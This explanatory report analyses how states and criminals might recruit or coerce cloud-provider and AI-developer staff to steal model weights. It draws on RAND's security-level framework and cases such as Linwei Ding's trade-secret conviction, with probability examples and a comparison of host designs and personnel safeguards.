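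| Extortion | Threatens someone, or their friends or family, with physical, legal or financial harm | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Candidate placement | Recruits and trains people before they apply for sensitive jobs | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Organizational leverage | Gains financial or legal power over an organization, for example by investing in it, and uses that power to get access | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Organizationally approved access | Gets access with the knowledge of some or all of the organization's leaders, often secretly | 2 | 3 | 5 |

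RAND's scores count any real step towards obtaining the weights and assume a target with only basic security, so a score of 4 for bribery doesn't mean that a bribe has a 60 to 80 per cent chance of yielding the weights. A provider that screens its staff and limits their access should do better, though RAND gives no scores for such a provider.

RAND argues that recruiting employees is easier and less risky than most people assume, because recruiters don't have to say who they work for and can choose a story to suit the target. An employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast, for instance, might agree to a plan that supposedly slows it down. Some people don't recognize a bribe because it looks like payment for trying a new product. A technician might accept a fee to test a "diagnostic tool" in a rack without knowing what it records.

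Extortion can also begin with a small favour that seems harmless, such as a copy of one file. The recruiter then threatens to report the employee unless they keep helping. States can make much worse threats. RAND cites accusations that Russia tried to force Ukrainian intelligence officers to spy by threatening to kill their families.

Participants in RAND's later study of research know-how, by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, rated human-intelligence threats as highly feasible for every grade of attacker. That includes amateurs, who score only 1 on all five vectors in the earlier study of weights. The difference makes sense, because an employee can give away a research idea in conversation but can't pass on a terabyte of weights that way. To steal weights, a recruit needs technical access, which the provider can remove.

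### Why a state's recruit is harder to stop than a disgruntled employee

RAND grades the whole operation, including the people and money behind the insider. A disgruntled employee acting alone counts as OC3, which SL3 is meant to stop. If an intelligence service recruits the same employee, its resources make the operation OC4, or OC5 if the operation is one of the state's top priorities. An SL4 system therefore has to withstand a state that already has an insider.

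Criminal gangs can bribe and threaten people too, so recruitment isn't a problem only at the higher levels. Bribery and extortion each score 4 at both OC3 and OC4. By RAND's usual rule, defences against bribery, extortion and organizationally approved access start at SL3, while defences against candidate placement and organizational leverage start at SL4.

A state's help matters more when provider staff cannot log in to the host. Where they can, an administrator with root can copy the weights with ordinary tools, so a gang that bribes one gains nearly as much as a state would. Without a staff login, a recruit has to hide a flaw in reviewed software or attach a device to a running machine, and both are much easier with an intelligence service's experts and equipment. Removing the login can therefore stop most of the attackers SL3 is meant to stop while a state could still get in.

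### The Google engineer who copied AI secrets

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to prosecutors, he uploaded confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account from May 2022 to May 2023. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the files described Google's AI chips, its GPU systems, a custom network card, and the software that coordinates thousands of chips. While copying the files, he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and he later founded his own company in China.

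In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. An FBI official quoted in the Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026) called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that the judge threw out the economic espionage part of the verdict in August. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, the judge found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended, during the period charged, that his actions would benefit the Chinese government.

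The trade-secret convictions stood. On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, more than the standard range of zero to six months. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him, according to Hess (2026), *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*.

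Ding fits OC3 on RAND's scale, as an insider acting mainly for himself. His case does not prove that a state recruited a cloud employee, and the files were not model weights, but it does show how long a theft can go on. He uploaded files for almost a year, though a thief with root access could copy a set of weights in an afternoon. Prosecutors say Ding downloaded the files to his own computer the following December, less than two weeks before he left the company.

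The case also shows a weakness in entry logs. Prosecutors said Ding had an intern use his badge while he was in China, so that he seemed to be at the office. A badge log shows only that someone used the badge at the door. A guard or a biometric check would have to confirm the identity of anyone entering a room that holds weights.

The stolen designs could also matter for weight security, because they covered the provider's own hardware, including a network card used in its cloud. A state that knew such designs in detail could look for flaws before recruiting anyone to exploit them.

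### Twitter, North Korea and Microsoft

In 2022 a US jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former manager at Twitter, of acting as an agent of Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors also charged Ali Alzabarah, an engineer who helped keep Twitter's systems running, with looking up the personal data of thousands of users for Saudi officials. He had left for Saudi Arabia in 2015, years before he was charged. Cloud providers employ many people in similar jobs, and the case shows that a state may find it easier to pay someone who already has access than to break in.

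North Korea has placed large numbers of technology workers in remote jobs under false identities, mostly to earn money for the state. In July 2025 a US court sentenced Christina Chapman, who kept company laptops for such workers at her home in Arizona, to eight and a half years in prison. Her scheme reached more than 300 American companies. RAND describes candidate placement as a costly method that relies on trained agents, but North Korea does it cheaply and on a large scale. A provider that lets remote staff get root access is exposed to this kind of placement. The risk is lower with technicians because they have to turn up in person.

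Microsoft used engineers in China to help maintain cloud systems for the US Department of Defense. American escorts with security clearances entered the engineers' commands, but often lacked the technical knowledge to judge what the commands would do. After press reports in July 2025, Microsoft said it would stop using engineers in China for this work. The reports didn't identify a theft, but any approval system is weak if the approver can't understand the request. The draft SL5 standard would let outside technicians work under escort, so it could have the same weakness.

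States have used maintenance workers against sites much better guarded than a commercial data center. RAND cites press reports that the attackers behind Stuxnet, the sabotage of Iran's nuclear program, set up several front companies to get a single mechanic into the Natanz site with a USB device.

These cases are a poor guide to how often such operations succeed, because they include only the ones that someone noticed. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the attacks by well-resourced states that they knew of had never become public.

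### A worked example with 400 administrators

A state needs to recruit or coerce only one employee with access, so its chance of success rises with the number of employees who have it. Suppose a provider has 400 employees with root access to its hosts, and a hostile state has a 0.1 per cent chance of succeeding with each of them. The chance that it fails with all 400 is 0.999⁴⁰⁰, or about 67 per cent, which leaves a 33 per cent chance that it succeeds with at least one.

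| Who can copy the weights | Calculation | Chance that the state succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of 400 people | 1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰ | 33% |
| Any one of 20 people | 1 − 0.999²⁰ | 2% |
| Any two of 20 people, acting together | 190 possible pairs × 0.001² | About 0.02% |

The middle row corresponds to RAND's SL3 limit of 20 people who can make copies. Cutting the group from 400 to 20 makes the theft about 17 times less likely. Requiring a second person makes it about a further 100 times less likely but adds some delay. A provider that can't reduce its number of administrators might therefore gain more by preventing any of them from acting alone.

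RAND's scores suggest that 0.1 per cent may be too low. An OC4 operation would need a roughly 0.2 to 0.4 per cent chance of bribing each person in a group of 400 to have a 60 to 80 per cent chance of bribing at least one. This comparison is loose, because RAND counts any real step towards the weights as a success. At 0.3 per cent each, the chance of bribing at least one of 20 people would be about 6 per cent.

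The risk also grows over time. If the state has a 0.1 per cent chance of turning each person in a single year, it has an 86 per cent chance of turning at least one of the 400 staff within five years. With 20 staff, the chance is about 10 per cent.

### Where the example misleads

A state looks for people with debts, grievances or relatives within its reach, rather than choosing targets at random. Suppose the state has a 5 per cent chance of recruiting or coercing each of ten vulnerable administrators, and a 0.1 per cent chance with each of the other 390. Its chance of succeeding with at least one rises from 33 to 59 per cent. A group of only 20 can also include a vulnerable person, but the provider has a better chance of noticing because it can get to know each of them well.

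The calculation for two people assumes that turning one has no effect on the other, which is often untrue when a state uses coercion. If the whole team works in one country, that country's government can threaten everyone at once. Even a 1 per cent chance of this would raise the chance of a successful theft from the 0.02 per cent in the table to about 1 per cent, a roughly 50-fold increase.

A recruit may also be able to deceive an honest approver with a convincing fault report. If that works half the time, the state's chance with 20 people is about 1 per cent, again about 50 times the figure in the table. Two-person rules work best when the approver understands the request and works in a different team, preferably in a different country.

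In the example, every success also does equal damage, but a malicious update can affect a whole fleet. Twenty release engineers may therefore be a greater danger than 20 administrators who are equally hard to recruit.

One omitted factor favours the defender: each target may report the approach. If one target in ten does so, a state that approaches 20 people has an 88 per cent chance of being reported at least once. A report does less harm to the state if the recruiter used a false identity, because the state may stay hidden. The report protects the weights only if the provider acts on it and warns the developer.

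### What is left under each design

The next table compares a host where staff have root access, a host with no staff login, and a host that has no staff login and also encrypts the weights to keep the provider from reading them. It assumes the developer controls the key server.

| The state controls | Staff hold root | No staff login | No staff login, with encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| One employee | An administrator can copy the weights | An engineer must slip a flaw past reviewers, or a technician must tap the hardware | A technician must tap the hardware |
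| Several employees | They can copy the weights and approve each other's access | They can release software that copies the weights | They still need to tap the hardware or find a flaw in the chip, but can help each other past the guards |
| The whole company | It can hand over a copy | It can write and sign software that copies the weights | It can give the state's experts time alone with the hardware |

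Removing the login helps most against a single employee working for a state. The state would then have to find someone in one of a few jobs, and that person would have to do something difficult without being caught. Adding encryption makes most engineers who write host software much less useful to the state.

Several employees working together are a more serious threat to a host without encryption. On AWS's Nitro hosts, a state would have to recruit the author of a software change and both reviewers. That is hard if they don't know each other, but easier if they are colleagues under the same government's control. RAND's SL4 benchmark requires a delay, such as 24 hours, between proposing a change to the code that handles the weights and approving it, so that more people can see the change and object. If a provider applied this rule to its host software, the state would also depend on nobody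 outside the group noticing the change and objecting during the delay.

With encryption, even a coerced group of provider engineers would need a flaw in the chip or a physical attack, like the memory attacks of 2025, to get the weights. A physical attack requires skilled people near the right machine.

At that point the developer's own employees may be easier targets. A researcher with permission to copy the weights is worth more to a state than a technician who can only tap a memory module. The chip maker's engineers also become more valuable, because they sign the firmware that the encryption depends on. A developer that spends heavily on excluding its provider should therefore check that its own staff aren't an easier route to the weights.

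None of the three designs prevents sabotage, which could hurt the developer badly in a crisis, although RAND's levels don't measure it.

### When a government compels the provider

A state with power over the company may not need to recruit anyone secretly. RAND notes that governments can require a supplier's help by law or make secret agreements with it. Its example of access approved by an organization is Carnivore, a wiretap tool that the FBI used with court authorization to monitor internet traffic around 2000.

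A state can even own the supplier. In Operation Rubicon, which RAND also cites, the CIA and German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines. This gave them access to classified information from dozens of countries for decades. Those countries could still have lost their secrets even if they had screened every technician who serviced the machines.

Many governments have legal powers over cloud companies. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work. In the United States, a court can order an American provider to hand over data under its control even when the servers are abroad. The safeguards on these powers differ greatly, but a developer has to consider what a provider could give up if it lost a court challenge or had no chance to bring one.

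If a provider's staff have root on the host, the provider can comply with a government order by copying the weights. If they have no way to log in, the government would have to make the provider build a tool for copying them. American law is unsettled on whether it can. In 2016 a court ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock an iPhone. Apple refused, and the FBI dropped the request after finding another way in, so no appeal court decided the question. A provider in a country with weaker courts may not be able to refuse.

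Encryption against the host gives the provider a stronger basis for saying it can't comply with a government order to hand over the weights, because writing new host software wouldn't be enough to extract them. The developer's key server could also refuse to send keys to a machine that had been changed. The protection is weakest if the provider designs its own chips, because the government could then order it to sign new chip firmware as well.

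Physical control also matters more when the state can act openly. A spy has to attach a device without the guards noticing, but a government that controls the building can dismiss the guards. RAND mentions soldiers who broke into data centers across Myanmar on the day of the 2021 coup and held resisting employees at gunpoint.

The developer can respond by keeping the weights out of countries whose governments it doesn't trust, and by putting its key server under a different government from the servers that run the model. It should also ask where the provider's remote staff live, since an administrator in another country may be able to access a server in Virginia. If the state is the developer's own government, host design matters less, because that government can order the developer directly.

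### Screening and reporting at SL3

The technical measures leave some people with power over the weights, and RAND's personnel measures are meant to reduce the risk from those people. Most of the personnel measures concern the developer's employees. They apply to provider staff through SL3's rule on suppliers.

At SL3, RAND expects background checks for every employee, as well as screening every six months for those with access to the weights. Screening can reveal unexplained money, a false identity or a hidden second job. It is less useful against extortion, because a loyal employee with a clean record can receive a threat the day after passing a check.

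Reporting may help more with that. RAND expects an employer to teach its staff what a suspicious approach looks like and whom to tell. It suggests that the security team stage fake approaches to see whether staff report them. It also cites a US Department of Defense study of employees convicted of stealing information. In almost 40 per cent of cases, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest, and in the rest, either nobody noticed or nobody told the researchers.

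RAND also wants employees to know that the company monitors their use of the weights and will prosecute theft. Knowing this may deter someone tempted by money, but it is unlikely to deter someone whose family is under threat or an agent who plans to leave the country.

Reducing the number of people with access makes good screening affordable. A provider could apply these measures to a few dozen release engineers and technicians without much difficulty, but applying them to hundreds of administrators in many countries would be expensive, and the checks would probably become a formality.

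### Counterintelligence at SL4

SL4's reliability program for people with direct access to the weights includes some monitoring of employees and, if possible, help from counterintelligence agencies. A provider can't easily replace that help. The provider may notice that an engineer has new debts, but only an intelligence agency is likely to know that the investor who paid them off works for a foreign intelligence service.

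RAND also recommends occasional integrity tests. It says it is unclear how well they predict misconduct, though some kinds seem to deter it. Staff also need instructions for going outside the company to report suspected illegitimate access, for example by contacting the FBI if a senior official is involved. This is one of the few measures that could help against access approved by the company's leaders.

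Screening technicians doesn't reveal who controls the provider, so a state's leverage over the company itself needs a different response. An investor with no server access might still persuade the provider to hire a particular repair contractor. A developer could extend SL4's vetting of its own investors to the owners and lenders of its GPU cloud, and to the data center's landlord.

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes that US intelligence agencies share warnings with AI companies and speed up security clearances for key staff. Government teams would also carry out realistic test attacks every quarter, including some that start with an insider's credentials. These tests could show whether a provider's restrictions hold against a state-level operation, which an ordinary commercial audit can't show.

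### The cost to staff

Better screening means less privacy for employees, because investigators may want to know about their debts, relationships, travel and foreign relatives, and may ask again every few months. Nevo, lead author of RAND's 2024 report, says screening AI staff may require exceptions to employment law, and cites the US nuclear industry as a precedent.

A government can most easily threaten people whose relatives live under its control, so a provider may be tempted to exclude everyone with family in certain countries. Such a rule would treat many loyal employees as suspects because of where they come from, and could be illegal. It would also miss recruits who act for money or out of conviction. RAND cites Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for years and claimed his motive was purely financial.

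Higher security levels place more restrictions on staff's daily lives. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect limits on researchers' travel and communication to reshape how organizations work, though they think protecting research know-how conflicts with productivity more than protecting weights does. Among the experts consulted for the 2024 report, the most controversial SL4 and SL5 measures were those that would greatly harm productivity, collaboration and culture. A technician who repairs servers for a modest wage may have even less reason than a well-paid researcher to accept such restrictions, and a provider that can't fill its shifts may start making exceptions.

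Staff under threat also need protection. RAND reserves bodyguards and similar help for SL5, but extortion already scores 4 at OC3, so at SL3 a provider should at least give staff a confidential way to ask for help. An employee who expects to lose their job for reporting a threat has a reason to give in to it. Nevo calls for clear procedures for contacting government agencies about threats, and suggests special protection for key people who could undermine a system on their own.

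Removing staff access to the weights can also protect the staff. Threatening an administrator who cannot read the weights achieves little, but this protects the administrator only if the people who might make the threat know it. A provider that has removed access therefore has good reason to say so publicly and to let outsiders verify it.
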